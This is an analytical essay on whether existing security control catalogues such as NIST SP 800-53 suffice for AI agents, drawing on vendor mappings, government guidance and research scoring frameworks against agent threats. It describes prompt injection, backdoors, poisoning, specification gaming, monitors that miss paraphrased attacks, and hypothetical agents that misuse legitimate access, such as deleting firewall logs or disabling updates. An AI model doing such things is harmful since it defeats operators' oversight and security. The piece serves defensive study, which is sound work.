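# Are existing security control catalogues sufficient for AI systems?

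## Control catalogues, AI agents and what "sufficient" can mean

A control catalogue is a published list of security safeguards, called controls, from which an organisation chooses those it will apply to its computers, staff and buildings. Each control states a requirement, such as locking an account after repeated failed logins, keeping backups, or giving nobody more access than their job needs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that writes technical standards, publishes one of the best-known catalogues, Special Publication 800-53. US federal agencies must select their controls from it. Companies elsewhere more often use Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard. Both catalogues reached their present form before companies began to let language models send emails, edit databases and run code.

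Security engineers and standards bodies now disagree about whether the catalogues are enough for such systems. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "enough". Following a single control from its text to its assessment helps show why.

### Least privilege in SP 800-53

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) sorts its controls into twenty families, each with a two-letter code. AC-6, in the access control (AC) family, is named least privilege. Its one-sentence text requires organisations to allow only the accesses "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks", both for users and for "processes acting on behalf of users". The mention of processes matters for AI because a process is a running program.

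Ten enhancements follow, each adding a more specific requirement to the base control. Several contain blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters, for the organisation to fill in.

| Enhancement | Requirement | What the organisation fills in |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6(1) | Authorise access to security functions and security-relevant information explicitly | Which people or roles, which functions, which information |
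| AC-6(2) | Make people with privileged access use ordinary accounts for ordinary work | Which functions or information count as security matters |
| AC-6(3) | Allow privileged commands over a network only for compelling needs, and document why | Which commands, which needs |
| AC-6(4) | Provide separate processing domains, such as virtual machines, for finer control of privileges | Nothing |
| AC-6(5) | Restrict privileged accounts | Which personnel or roles may hold them |
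| AC-6(6) | Bar outsiders from privileged access | Nothing |
| AC-6(7) | Review privileges periodically and remove those without a current need | How often, and for which roles or classes of users |
| AC-6(8) | Stop software from running at higher privileges than the user who runs it | Which software |
| AC-6(9) | Log the use of privileged functions | Nothing |
| AC-6(10) | Stop ordinary users from executing privileged functions | Nothing |

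The catalogue's practical effect depends largely on the third column. FedRAMP, the US programme that vets cloud services for federal use, fills in some of the blanks for providers seeking its approval. For AC-6(8), FedRAMP's *Access Control* sets the value "any software except software explicitly documented". A cloud provider under that rule cannot let an AI agent run with more rights than the person who started it, unless the provider has documented the exception. An organisation outside FedRAMP could fill the same blank with a few old applications, omit its agent, and still formally meet the requirement.

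No organisation applies the whole catalogue. An agency first rates a system as low, moderate or high impact, based on the harm a breach would do, and a companion volume, SP 800-53B, prescribes a baseline of controls for each level. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an online copy of the catalogue, marks AC-6 (least privilege) for the moderate and high baselines. Least privilege is therefore optional for a low-impact system, even though it is in the catalogue. Organisations can add controls to a baseline or drop them, and NIST also publishes overlays, which are sets of controls selected and adapted for one kind of system. Its planned overlays include one for AI agents.

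### How an assessor checks a control

NIST's *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022), the current revision of another companion volume, gives a procedure for checking each control. When NIST released the draft, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), it described the aim as finding out how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". A control can meet the first two criteria and fail the third. For example, an administrator may enter a firewall rule correctly, and the firewall may drop exactly the traffic it should, while the attacker gets in by another route.

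*Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) defines three assessment methods for contractors who hold sensitive government information, with procedures taken from SP 800-53A. Assessors can review or analyse documents, mechanisms and activities (examine), hold discussions with the people responsible (interview), or exercise a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and "compare actual with expected behavior" (test).

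Their procedure for privileged accounts, which draws on AC-6(2) and AC-6(5), illustrates the work involved. The assessor must determine whether the organisation has defined who may hold privileged accounts, whether only those people hold them, and whether they must switch to ordinary accounts for ordinary tasks. The assessor can choose to examine the access control policy, the list of privileged accounts, audit records, configuration settings or the system security plan. The assessor also interviews system administrators, security staff and whoever decides on privileges, and tests the mechanisms that implement least privilege.

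The result is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". Ross and Pillitteri allow the second finding when the assessor has found an anomaly or could not get enough information to decide, so a safeguard that nobody can check gets the same label as one that may be broken.

ISO/IEC 27001 is mainly a management standard, which requires an organisation to set up a process for assessing its own risks and deciding how to treat them. Annex A of the 2022 edition is a reference list of 93 short controls, grouped as organisational, people, physical and technological. Longer guidance is in a separate standard, ISO/IEC 27002. Unlike SP 800-53, Annex A has no baselines by impact level and no enhancements. The organisation chooses controls based on its risk assessment, compares them with Annex A, and records in a "statement of applicability" which controls it adopted and why it left out the others.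 An outside body then audits the management system and issues a certificate. Least privilege has no entry of its own and falls under several controls on access rights. The two catalogues overlap only in part. According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 AC-6*, a vendor's page and so a rough guide at best, an organisation certified to ISO 27001 already has evidence for 163 of 300 SP 800-53 controls.

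### AI agents and three of their properties

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output causes actions in other systems. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which defines an agent system more fully as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The scaffolding may also coordinate several sub-agents, and some organisations run these systems with little or no human oversight.

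The scaffolding typically works in a loop. It sends the model a block of text containing the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents the job involves. If the model replies with a command, such as a database query or an email to send, the scaffolding runs it, adds the result to the block and sends the block back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns an answer instead of a command. NIST limited its request to agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", which excludes chatbots that only produce text.

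US agencies now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", under an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The new term covers the same technologies as the old one, and earlier documents are unchanged, according to the text of the order in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. NIST renamed its project on AI overlays to match, according to the 20 October 2026 entry in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. However, SI was already the code for the System and Information Integrity family in SP 800-53. Below, except in titles and quotations, "AI" stands for both terms and "SI" for the control family.

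People who call agents unpredictable tend to run together three properties that can occur separately.

An AI agent can produce different outputs or take different actions when given the same input twice (non-determinism), in large part because the software draws each word from a set of likely ones. NIST's catalogue already deals with variation in biometrics. AC-7(3) caps the number of failed biometric logins, and NIST states in its discussion of that enhancement that "Biometrics are probabilistic in nature". A fingerprint reader sometimes rejects an authorised user or accepts a stranger, but organisations can still secure buildings with one because engineers can measure the error rate of a device that performs one check on one kind of input. An agent's input is whatever people write, so its measured error rate is a much weaker guide to how it will handle the next input.

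Learned behaviour results from training and is not written in any specification or code that a reviewer could check. A reviewer can find the line in a payroll program that decides who gets a bonus, but a language model contains billions of numerical values and no such line. If an operator removed all randomness, the agent would do the same thing each time it met the same input, but nobody could work out beforehand, by reading the model, what it would do with a new one. A lottery program's output, by contrast, changes on every run, yet a reviewer can read every rule that produces it.

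An AI agent lacks a boundary between instructions and data because its standing instructions reach the model in the same block of text as the email it is processing. A well-built database application sends commands separately from values, so if a customer types a command into the name field, the application simply stores it as a name. Prompt injection exploits the missing boundary. An attacker plants text in the data, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. Developers label the parts of the block and train models to respect the labels, but this behaviour is learned and therefore difficult to check.

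SP 800-53 also addresses this problem through AC-4, which governs the flow of information between systems. In its discussion of filters, NIST concedes that it is hard to write rules for judging the sensitivity of unstructured data, including ordinary written language. For transfers between security domains, AC-4(14) requires filters that accept only "fully enumerated formats". Where software cannot make the decision alone, AC-4(9) provides for human review. These controls are sound for a military network, but an agent that handles correspondence is useful because it accepts free text, and an operator who allowed only enumerated formats would lose that benefit.

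### The two positions

One side holds that AI agents are a new surface for old risks. An agent is a running program with an account, and it can reach only what its account and tools can reach. If ordinary software decides whether each request goes through, the decision is the same whatever text the model produced. Engineers call this enforcement outside the model. Defenders of the catalogues can add that organisations have always had to secure systems against the actions of employees, who are also unpredictable, easily deceived and impossible to inspect like source code. NIST justifies the logging in AC-6(9) by citing the misuse of privileged functions "either intentionally or unintentionally by authorized users". Separation of duties and approval by a second person likewise work without any specification of how an employee thinks. On this view, most incidents with agents come from a failure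 to apply existing controls, and organisations that neglect those controls would neglect a new catalogue too.

The other side holds that controls rest on assumptions that were true of ordinary software, so the people who wrote the controls seldom had to state them. Least privilege assumes that someone can list what a task requires. Input checks assume that data differ from commands, and testing assumes that a system that behaved well before will do so again. Agents make all of these assumptions less reliable. People on this side accept that enforcement outside the model helps, but they object that operators want agents to use discretion within their permissions, and an agent can do serious damage without exceeding them. They also think that comparing agents to employees makes agents seem safer than they are. Clerks differ from one another, so a trick that fools one may fail on the next, whereas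 thousands of copies of one model can share a weakness and act on it within minutes.

The employee argument seems to me the stronger of the two on whether suitable controls exist, but the weaker on whether anyone can tell that they work.

### The request for information of January 2026

NIST's request for advice gives each side some support. It opens with risks that agents share with other software, such as exploitable flaws in authentication or memory management, and sets them aside. It then names three kinds of risk that come from the machine learning model inside the agent.

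The first risk is adversarial data. An attacker may plant instructions in material that the agent will read, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection, or may poison the model's training data. The second is a compromised model, in which somebody has deliberately placed a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. The third is that an uncompromised model may threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information even without an attacker, for instance through "specification gaming", where it meets its goal as literally stated but defeats the goal's purpose.

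Indirect prompt injection depends on the missing boundary. Poisoning, backdoors and specification gaming depend on learned behaviour, since a reviewer who could read a model's rules would have a fair chance of spotting any of them. None of these risks depends on variation between runs, the property people mention most often of the three, but variation makes all of them harder to catch in a test.

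The request also covers both established and AI-specific remedies. NIST observes that some organisations draw on established practice, including least privilege and "zero trust" designs, which do not trust traffic merely because it comes from inside the network. Others use methods with no close counterpart in ordinary software, such as an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the instructions a model receives by their source. In question 2(e), NIST asks the public which existing cybersecurity guidelines are most relevant to agents and, in the third part, whether existing best practices "may not be appropriate" for them.

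The document is weak evidence for either position, though, because NIST was asking questions and had decided in advance to ask about the novel risks. The request does establish that NIST, which is responsible for SP 800-53, regarded the matter as open at the start of 2026.

### Coverage, working assumption and assurance

"Sufficient" can refer to three tests, and a control may pass one and fail another. The coverage test is whether the catalogue contains a control that addresses the harm. The working assumption test is whether an AI system meets the conditions the control needs to work. The assurance test is whether an assessor can produce evidence that the control works.

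Long before AI agents arrived, standards bodies distinguished what a control does from assurance, which the abstract of NIST's SP 800-53 describes as "the measure of confidence" in what the control provides. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, whose catalogue follows SP 800-53, lists assurance activities alongside the controls and groups those activities into levels of increasing rigour.

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer customers' emails. The agent can read the order database, send email and issue refunds, which the shop's policy caps at $50.

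Coverage is easy. The agent is a process acting on behalf of a user, so AC-6 applies to it as written.

The working assumption is only partly true. Least privilege requires someone to know which access a task needs. For a program that prints shipping labels, a developer can tell from the code. The agent has to handle whatever customers write, so the shop must grant it every access an email might require. Each access is necessary, but together they allow the agent to send one customer's address to another. AC-6, the least-privilege control, is very useful because it limits how far the damage can spread, but it does not govern what the agent does with the access it properly holds.

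Assurance depends on where the shop enforces the refund cap. If the payment system rejects any refund above $50 from the agent's account, the assessor can use that account to request $51 and confirm that the request fails. The same request will fail tomorrow, whatever the model produces. Actual behaviour matches expected behaviour, so the finding is "satisfied".

Now suppose the cap exists only as a sentence in the agent's standing instructions. The assessor examines the instructions and finds the sentence, and the administrators confirm it in interviews. The assessor then tests the cap by emailing a request for a $200 refund, which the agent declines. This shows only that the agent declined one email on one run. The same email might succeed next week, or a differently worded one might override the instruction, and the assessor has no code to read that would settle either point. AC-6 still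 covers the agent, but the assessor lacks the information to decide whether the restriction works. Under Ross and Pillitteri's rules, that is grounds for "other than satisfied".

Moving the cap into the payment system fixes this failure but leaves a smaller one. AC-6 also requires each access to be necessary, and AC-6(7) calls for periodic reviews to confirm the need. The agent's logs show which accesses it used last month, but next month's emails may require different ones. For a human clerk, a manager vouches for the need and the assessor usually accepts it. Defenders of the catalogues can fairly ask why an agent should face a stricter standard. The best reply is probably that managers can better predict how a clerk will use an unneeded permission than how an agent will. That reply rests on current evidence and could weaken as organisations gain experience with agents.

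## A mapping of AI agents onto 47 existing controls

In *Your NIST 800-53 Controls Already Cover AI Agents* (19 February 2026), the German security consultancy dig8ital makes the plainest case that the catalogues suffice. The firm counts 1,189 controls in SP 800-53, picks out 47 that apply to AI agents, and tells companies that they need no new framework or budget.

The firm, dig8ital, sells the kind of help it recommends. Its article ends by offering a free first strategy session, and it also markets a suite of AI agents that do security work. These commercial interests are a reason to check the figures, though companies selling new AI security frameworks have the opposite incentive.

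### The argument

dig8ital's reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI agents do harm through privilege escalation (gaining rights nobody meant to grant), data exfiltration (moving data out of the organisation), supply chain compromise (an attack by way of a supplier) and unauthorised access.
2. SP 800-53 already contains controls against all four.
3. So an organisation that applies those controls to its agents needs no other framework.

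dig8ital calls agents "a new surface for existing categories of risk", but it tells companies to treat them as untrusted components because they are non-deterministic, outsiders can influence them and they act with delegated authority. Companies already make similar assumptions about contractors and outside services. The advice to treat agents as untrusted is the best part of the argument, since a control that assumes nothing about how an agent will behave cannot fail because the agent behaved unexpectedly.

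The catalogue seems to have controls against the four harms, but agents can probably do harm in other ways too. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), guidance from the cyber security agencies of five countries, gives the example of an agent whose job is to keep a system running, which might disable security updates because they cause reboots. This would be none of the four harms, because the agent would be using rights it properly holds, no data would leave, no supplier would be at fault, and no intruder would get in.

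dig8ital supplies a similar case itself. dig8ital's *The CISO's Rosetta Stone* (2026), a longer article for chief information security officers, describes a personnel agent with instructions to clear a backlog. The agent cuts off contractors' access and archives their files.

The firm could repair its argument by adding a fifth category, the harmful use of legitimate access. It would then have to show that the catalogue deals with that category too, and its case for this is weaker. For the personnel agent it names AC-6 (least privilege), CM-7 (least functionality, or removing features a system does not need) and IR-4 (incident handling). If closing contractors' accounts is part of the agent's job, AC-6 and CM-7 both permit it, and IR-4 helps only after the contractors have lost their access.

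The conclusion also assumes that the controls still work when they restrain an agent, a premise dig8ital leaves out. Following one agent through the mapping shows where that premise is plausible.

### One agent across four boundaries

dig8ital bases its mapping on SP-027, a reusable security design. Open Security Architecture published SP-027 in early February 2026 to show how companies can connect agents to their systems securely, according to its *OSA AI Security Suite*. dig8ital takes four zones from the design: people, the environment in which the agent runs, the company's own systems, and the model provider.

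Suppose a sales clerk starts the agent on the morning's mail. AC-3 (access enforcement) requires software to check each action against a policy before allowing it. dig8ital wants that policy to account for the clerk's role, the agent's own permissions and the sensitivity of the data. The firm reads AC-6 as applying to each task separately, so the agent's permissions change from one task to the next. Logs under AU-2 and AU-3 link the clerk's request to the agent's actions, and a person approves actions above a set level of risk.

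While the agent runs, SC-39 (process isolation) keeps its memory separate from that of other programs, and CM-7 removes tools it doesn't need. SC-4 requires the company to clear temporary data between sessions so that one customer's details don't appear in the next customer's reply. One of the emails may contain a planted instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. dig8ital calls this the AI equivalent of SQL injection and assigns it to SI-3, the control for malicious code. Nine days earlier, in a shorter article with the same main title, dig8ital had assigned it to SI-10, the control for input validation. The change suggests that the catalogue has several controls related to prompt injection but none written for it.

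Next the agent queries the order database. IA-2 gives it its own credentials, and AC-2 requires someone to manage its account like an employee's, with automatic suspension after 90 days without use. SC-7 (boundary protection) sends the query through a gateway that limits and records requests. SI-10 is used differently here, to check the agent's output before a company system accepts it. If an email tricks the agent into requesting the entire customer table, the gateway can block the request. These controls are the strongest part of the mapping because they all act outside the model. But checking a query's form will not catch a well-formed request for the wrong customer's order.

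The text of the mail also leaves the company, because the model runs on a provider's computers. SC-8 encrypts the traffic, SC-7 screens it for data that should stay inside, and SA-9 puts security duties into the provider's contract. These controls work as they would for any supplier. Under SR-3, dig8ital wants the wholesaler to pin the model version and run its own benchmarks on a schedule, in case the model's behaviour changes. That is sensible, but it cannot establish how safe the model was to begin with. Supply chain controls assume that a customer can inspect what it buys, but the *SAFE-AI Full Report* from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, observes that most organisations will run models they acquired with little or no means of determining the risks.

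### Errors and omissions in the list

dig8ital's table contains 49 controls, not 47. The *Rosetta Stone* article, two days later, announces 47 again and lists 24. Three of those 24 are missing from the earlier table: SI-7 (integrity of software and information), SR-11 (authenticity of components) and IR-1 (incident response policy). Nothing in the argument depends on the exact number, but the slips suggest that nobody counted.

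dig8ital's table also lists only base controls, not their enhancements, so it leaves out AC-6(8), which bars software from running with more rights than its user has.

The more important omissions from the table include the whole contingency planning family, which covers backups and recovery, as well as CA-2 (control assessments), CA-8 (penetration testing) and SA-11 (testing by developers). dig8ital does include some checking, through CA-7 (continuous monitoring) and RA-5 (vulnerability scanning). But a company that worked strictly from the table would find no control requiring anyone to attack the agent before it went live, or to assess whether the other controls worked.

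SP 800-53 contains everything that dig8ital left out, so the omissions are faults in the firm's list, not the catalogue. If anything, they support the claim that the catalogue covers AI agents, but they offer less support for the claim that a company can apply the list as it is.

In its article of 10 February, dig8ital tells companies to expect gaps in the management of non-human identities, in configuration management for prompts and in incident response for AI. It regards all three as gaps in what companies do, which they can close by updating their existing controls. That is probably true of many companies, especially those whose developers gave an agent broad access because it was easier. The firm's promise of "no new budget line" is less believable, because its own recommendations include a dedicated gateway, isolated containers and a system for issuing short-lived credentials.

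The least supported claim is dig8ital's statement in the *Rosetta Stone* article that existing controls "already cover approximately 80% of AI agent risk". The firm gives no source or method for the figure. It could be a share of attack types, incidents or expected losses, and each would need different evidence. Later, the firm goes through lists of AI risks from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues common security flaws, and finds an existing control for every risk.

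Full coverage is easy to reach this way. One of the OWASP risks is overreliance, in which staff stop checking what an agent produces. dig8ital matches it with RA-3 (risk assessment), IR-1 (incident response policy) and AU-6 (review of logs). An organisation can assess any risk it can name, so RA-3 covers overreliance only in the sense that it covers every other risk, including flooding.

### The official versions

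Governments make a more careful case, and they aren't selling consulting services. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, jointly published the Australian guidance. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency that co-wrote it, announced its release on 1 May. The agencies tell organisations to handle AI security within established frameworks and not as a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems", which run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats.

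An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it introduces agents. Most entries are familiar: least privilege, credentials that expire when a job ends, supply chain risk management, and incident response plans that staff regularly test.

Three of the guidance's five hypothetical scenarios also involve familiar mistakes. A procurement agent has broad access to finance, mail and contracts, and nobody reviews its permissions after the first day. A support agent relies on old authorisation decisions instead of checking again for each request. A patching agent can write to the whole file system, so when a malicious insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it does both. The controls on dig8ital's list would have prevented or limited each of these. A fourth scenario fits the list less well. Several agents pass tasks back and forth, accept one another's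 invented results as fact and then choose a harmful tool, and no single bug explains the failure.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also have doubts that dig8ital does not share. They describe the relevant standards as immature and warn that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents. Identical prompts can lead to different actions, which makes assurance harder. They say the gaps in evaluation methods for agents make reliable validation "nearly impossible". The agencies therefore advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

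That advice is hard to reconcile with the view that existing controls are enough. A company that trusts the controls on its payroll software does not restrict the software to unimportant payments. Defenders of that view can fairly answer that existing risk management prescribes limiting a system's use when controls leave too much risk. But then the frameworks suffice for agents partly by keeping them away from most of the work companies want them to do.

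One entry in the agencies' appendix requires organisations to build in only components that "the owner fully understands" and whose risks the owner accepts. An owner can do this for a conventional software library, though it takes a lot of work. But nobody fully understands a language model in that sense, because its behaviour is learned, so an owner who took the requirement literally could never deploy an agent.

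The US defence department had taken a similar approach the previous July. Its tailoring guide for AI (DoD, 2025) applies the department's existing risk management process to AI systems, but requires tailoring, or adjusting the set of controls to the system, because of their "unique security considerations". The department matched threats at each stage of an AI system's life to controls from CNSSI 1253, the instruction that governs the selection of controls for US national security systems. It drew the threats from interviews with its own experts, internal analysis and ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. The guide relies heavily on ATLAS, which is a poor source for identifying harm that an agent does without an attacker because it covers attackers' techniques.

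The department's mapping is nevertheless more useful than dig8ital's, because the process continues after the mapping. System owners choose which of the suggested controls are appropriate and feasible, document every departure from the baseline, and track unresolved risks until someone closes them. An authorising official then decides whether the system may operate. DoD also tells teams to find out which protections a model inherits from the infrastructure it runs on. A hosting platform's encryption, for example, protects the model's files but does not affect what the model writes in an email.

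NIST has expressed the same general view. In *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), its slides for a September 2025 event, NIST predicts that the controls for AI will "largely be similar" to those for any software. dig8ital makes the claim without the qualifier "largely".

### Different selections from one catalogue

If the catalogue settled which controls apply to agents, people who searched it independently should produce similar lists. In *SentinelAgent*, Patil (2026) selected 20 controls for US federal agencies' agent chains, in which one agent hands part of a job to another. Patil included every control that relates to at least one step of such a handover, such as calling a tool or revoking a permission, and excluded controls that concern only people or only network equipment.

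Aurelius and Vitruvius (2026) made another selection when they revised their pattern SP-027, *Secure LLM Usage*. The revision appeared on 22 February, three days after dig8ital's mapping, and covers language models in general.

| Selection | Subject | Controls listed | Shared with dig8ital's table of 19 February | Testing controls (CA-2, CA-8, SA-11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dig8ital, 19 February | AI agents | 49 | – | None |
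| dig8ital, 21 February | AI agents | 24 | 21 | None |
| Aurelius and Vitruvius | Language models | 26 | 19 | CA-2, SA-11 |
| Patil | Handovers between agents | 20 | 18 | None |

Ten controls appear in dig8ital's table, Patil's table and the revised SP-027. They cover access enforcement, information flow, logging, log review, monitoring, incident handling, outside services and network boundaries. Least privilege is not among the ten because Aurelius and Vitruvius leave it out of the revised pattern. They refer readers to a separate pattern for agents in *Secure Agentic AI Frameworks* (Aurelius and Vitruvius, 2026), for which they chose 33 controls.

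Much of the variation comes from scope, which is fine because the catalogue's users are supposed to select controls. Some of it comes from judgement. Patil excludes SC-5 (protection against denial of service) as a matter of network infrastructure, and dig8ital omits it too, but the Five Eyes agencies describe attacks that disable agents by using up their computing power, memory or calls to other services. The number 47 therefore reflects one firm's decisions about which controls to include, and is a poor measure of how much of the problem the catalogue solves.

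SP-027 also disagrees with the conclusion that dig8ital drew from it. The revised version opens by claiming that language models introduce "fundamentally new security risks", because nobody can formally validate their input and their output is probabilistic. Aurelius and Vitruvius nevertheless address those risks in the pattern with controls from SP 800-53. People on opposite sides of the dispute can thus produce the same kind of mapping, so a mapping cannot show which side is right.

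These mappings show that SP 800-53 contains controls that apply to AI agents. But a mapping gives every control one row regardless of how well it works, and Patil's experiments show how much the effectiveness of controls can differ.

For AC-6, Patil uses a central service made of ordinary software. When an agent tries to pass permissions to another agent, the service blocks any that the first agent doesn't hold, however the request is worded. For SI-4 (system monitoring), Patil uses a keyword filter and a language classifier to judge whether a task still serves what the user originally wanted. Tested alone against careful paraphrases, this check caught 3 of 23 attacks.

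Other checks in the system made up for the weakness by restricting which calls an agent can make and which types of output it can return. The full system stopped all 150 attacks in Patil's own benchmark without blocking any of the 366 harmless requests. But Patil concedes that the output check cannot detect manipulated content inside a permitted type of output. An agent that answers mail returns free text, which is a permitted type, so the check cannot detect manipulation in its replies. A compliance officer reading the table would still see SI-4 listed and count it as covered.

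## Sixteen security frameworks scored against 193 threats

Unlike a mapping, scoring can in principle distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored sixteen published frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together, in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. They wrote the study for Crew Scaler, a US organisation with a pending application for charitable status, in response to NIST's January 2026 request for information.

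Nguyen and colleagues argue that most frameworks assume a program follows a fixed path, trust boundaries are clear, each run starts afresh, and someone can recognise hostile input. They think teams of agents break all four assumptions because the agents share memory, pass permissions along and act on one another's messages. If they are right, frameworks should score badly against threats specific to such teams.

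### From 1,700 candidate threats to a score

The team first compiled a description of multi-agent systems in 86 chapters. A generative AI model then went through the description part by part and proposed about 1,700 threats. It was instructed to explain why each one differed from the risks already documented for single AI models. A professional with an NVIDIA certificate in agentic AI did the first review and removed or rewrote threats that were redundant, wrong or out of scope.

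In the third phase, the team planned a literature search for each threat. The abstract describes the fourth phase as the scoring, but the method chapter describes it as running those searches, which were still under way. The team therefore scored the frameworks before it had finished checking what other researchers knew about the threats.

Nguyen and colleagues grouped the threats into 193 items in nine categories and scored each framework on each item. A score of 1 meant minimal guidance, 2 meant moderate, indirect coverage, and 3 meant a direct and specific mitigation. The scale had no zero, so a framework that ignored an item still got 1. They expected an average of at least 2 but didn't explain why that was the right minimum.

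The highest averages in each category came from four frameworks: OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, MITRE's ATLAS, a generative AI toolkit from the US defence department's digital and AI office (CDAO), and a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA).

| Category | What the threats involve | Items | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-tool coupling | Steering an agent's use of its tools | 21 | OWASP, 2.00 |
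| Data leakage | Data escaping through output, memory or network traffic | 34 | CDAO, 1.71 |
| Injection | Planted instructions | 7 | OWASP, CDAO and ATLAS, 2.14 |
| Identity and provenance | False claims about who or what produced a message | 19 | OWASP, 2.16 |
| Memory poisoning | False entries in what agents store | 16 | OWASP, 2.12 |
| Non-determinism | Behaviour that varies or changes over time | 34 | CDAO, 1.68 |
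| Trust exploitation | One agent deceiving another | 34 | ATLAS, 2.09 |
| Timing and monitoring | Gaps in logs and oversight | 12 | ENISA, 1.83 |
| Workflow architecture | Weaknesses in how agents' work is organised | 16 | ATLAS, 2.06 |

Averaged over all sixteen frameworks, no category reached 2. Memory poisoning scored highest, at 1.578, and data leakage scored 1.340. Non-determinism scored lowest, at 1.231, which means at most about 23% of its marks were above the minimum.

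OWASP ranked first overall, scoring 2 or 3 on 126 of the 193 items (65.3%). It earned a 3, meaning it offered a direct and specific mitigation, on only 28 items, or about one in seven. The lowest-ranked framework, a set of ethics guidelines from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, scored 2 or 3 on 12 items (6.2%).

The abstract makes the stronger claim that no framework covers a majority of any category. This cannot be true, since a framework that covers 65.3% of all items must cover more than half of at least one category.

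The frameworks also do much better in combination than their average scores indicate. Only five threats scored 1 under every framework, so an organisation that consulted all sixteen would find at least indirect guidance on the other 188. Three of the five concern two specialised planning methods for agents, Monte Carlo tree search and hierarchical task networks. Another is called "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", and it is hard to see how any framework could offer a specific mitigation for that.

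### What counts as non-determinism

The first item under non-determinism covers text that agents produce in real time. Three of its four threats are fair examples of what the frameworks were scored against.

A model usually sends its answer a few words at a time. If one agent passes this stream to another, the second may act on harmful text before a safety filter has checked the whole answer. An auditor who later replays the same input may get different words with different timing, so the harmful passage may never reappear.

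Coding assistants can similarly show a programmer a suggestion containing a security flaw for 50 to 500 milliseconds before a filter removes it. Logs rarely record suggestions the programmer didn't accept, so the flawed suggestion may leave no trace.

Attackers can also exploit the randomness in a model's choice of words by repeating a request until a rare, dangerous answer comes up. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is, and a developer who tests with the temperature at zero may never see the dangerous answer.

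The repeated requests and the failed replay depend on variation between runs, but the late filter is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which process finishes first. Programmers knew about race conditions long before language models. Holding the text back until the filter has finished fixes the problem. An organisation could require this under AC-4, the control for information flow, though responses would be somewhat slower.

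The category also includes model updates that vendors make after customers have tested the model. Customers can handle much of this through ordinary configuration management, such as pinning the version. So a low score for "non-determinism" partly reflects problems that have little to do with randomness.

### How far to trust the scores

The biggest problem is how Nguyen and colleagues chose the threats. They designed their prompts to exclude findings that NIST had already addressed, and named its AI Risk Management Framework and its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as examples. They then scored those two documents together as one of the sixteen frameworks. A document will do poorly against a list that leaves out what it already covers. The low averages would be fair evidence of gaps in current guidance, but they can't show what share of all threats the guidance handles.

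The review of the model's proposals also looks light. One non-determinism threat lists attack success rates "ranging from 11% to 550%". A single memory poisoning item contains three versions of a scenario in which staff gradually relax the quality thresholds for stored documents, and two versions of an attack that backdates a timestamp.

The method and scoring chapters do not identify the scorers or report how often two people independently gave the same mark. Agreement matters because distinguishing "minimal" from "indirect" takes judgement. A slightly stricter or more lenient scorer could change the gap between non-determinism and data leakage, which is 0.109 on a scale from 1 to 3.

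Every item counts equally, regardless of its likelihood or potential harm. Non-determinism has 34 items and injection has 7, so non-determinism has almost five times the weight in the overall percentages, although injection has the longer record of actual attacks. The items also vary widely in size. The first one under workflow architecture contains at least 149 threats but gets a single score. A promotional article on the trade site CIO Influence refers to more than 1,000 risk items, but the frameworks were scored on only 193. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the threats are plausible attacks, not necessarily confirmed vulnerabilities in any product.

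Still, some of the gaps are probably real. Two groups have found omissions in OWASP's guidance, the strongest framework, and this is better evidence than any of the percentages. The second group's paper, *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025), draws on research into multi-agent security to describe threats the guidance leaves out. In one, agents that are each safe on their own cause harm through the way they coordinate. In another, an agent that checks other agents' work confuses messages from agents with different roles.

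### No general catalogue among the sixteen

Nguyen and colleagues did not score SP 800-53 or ISO/IEC 27001, though they mention that MITRE's SAFE-AI report takes countermeasures to the attacks in ATLAS from SP 800-53.

Three of the sixteen list threats or attacks with countermeasures: ATLAS, OWASP's initiative, and ATFAA/SHIELD, by two engineers at Amazon Web Services. Six deal mainly with governance and responsible use. These are NIST's risk management framework and its generative AI profile, the CDAO toolkit, the Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines, the defence department's strategy for responsible AI, and an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. Another six give security advice to people who build or run AI systems, including Google's paper on secure agents and a Cisco tool for a single communication protocol.

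The defence department's tailoring guide is the closest of the sixteen to a control catalogue, because its controls carry the same codes as those in SP 800-53. Its highest score, and its only 3, was for attacks on the computers and networks underneath the agents, where its configuration management, supply chain, access and logging controls all applied. Nguyen and colleagues found no control in the guide that applied to instructions hidden in web pages or in the written descriptions of tools.

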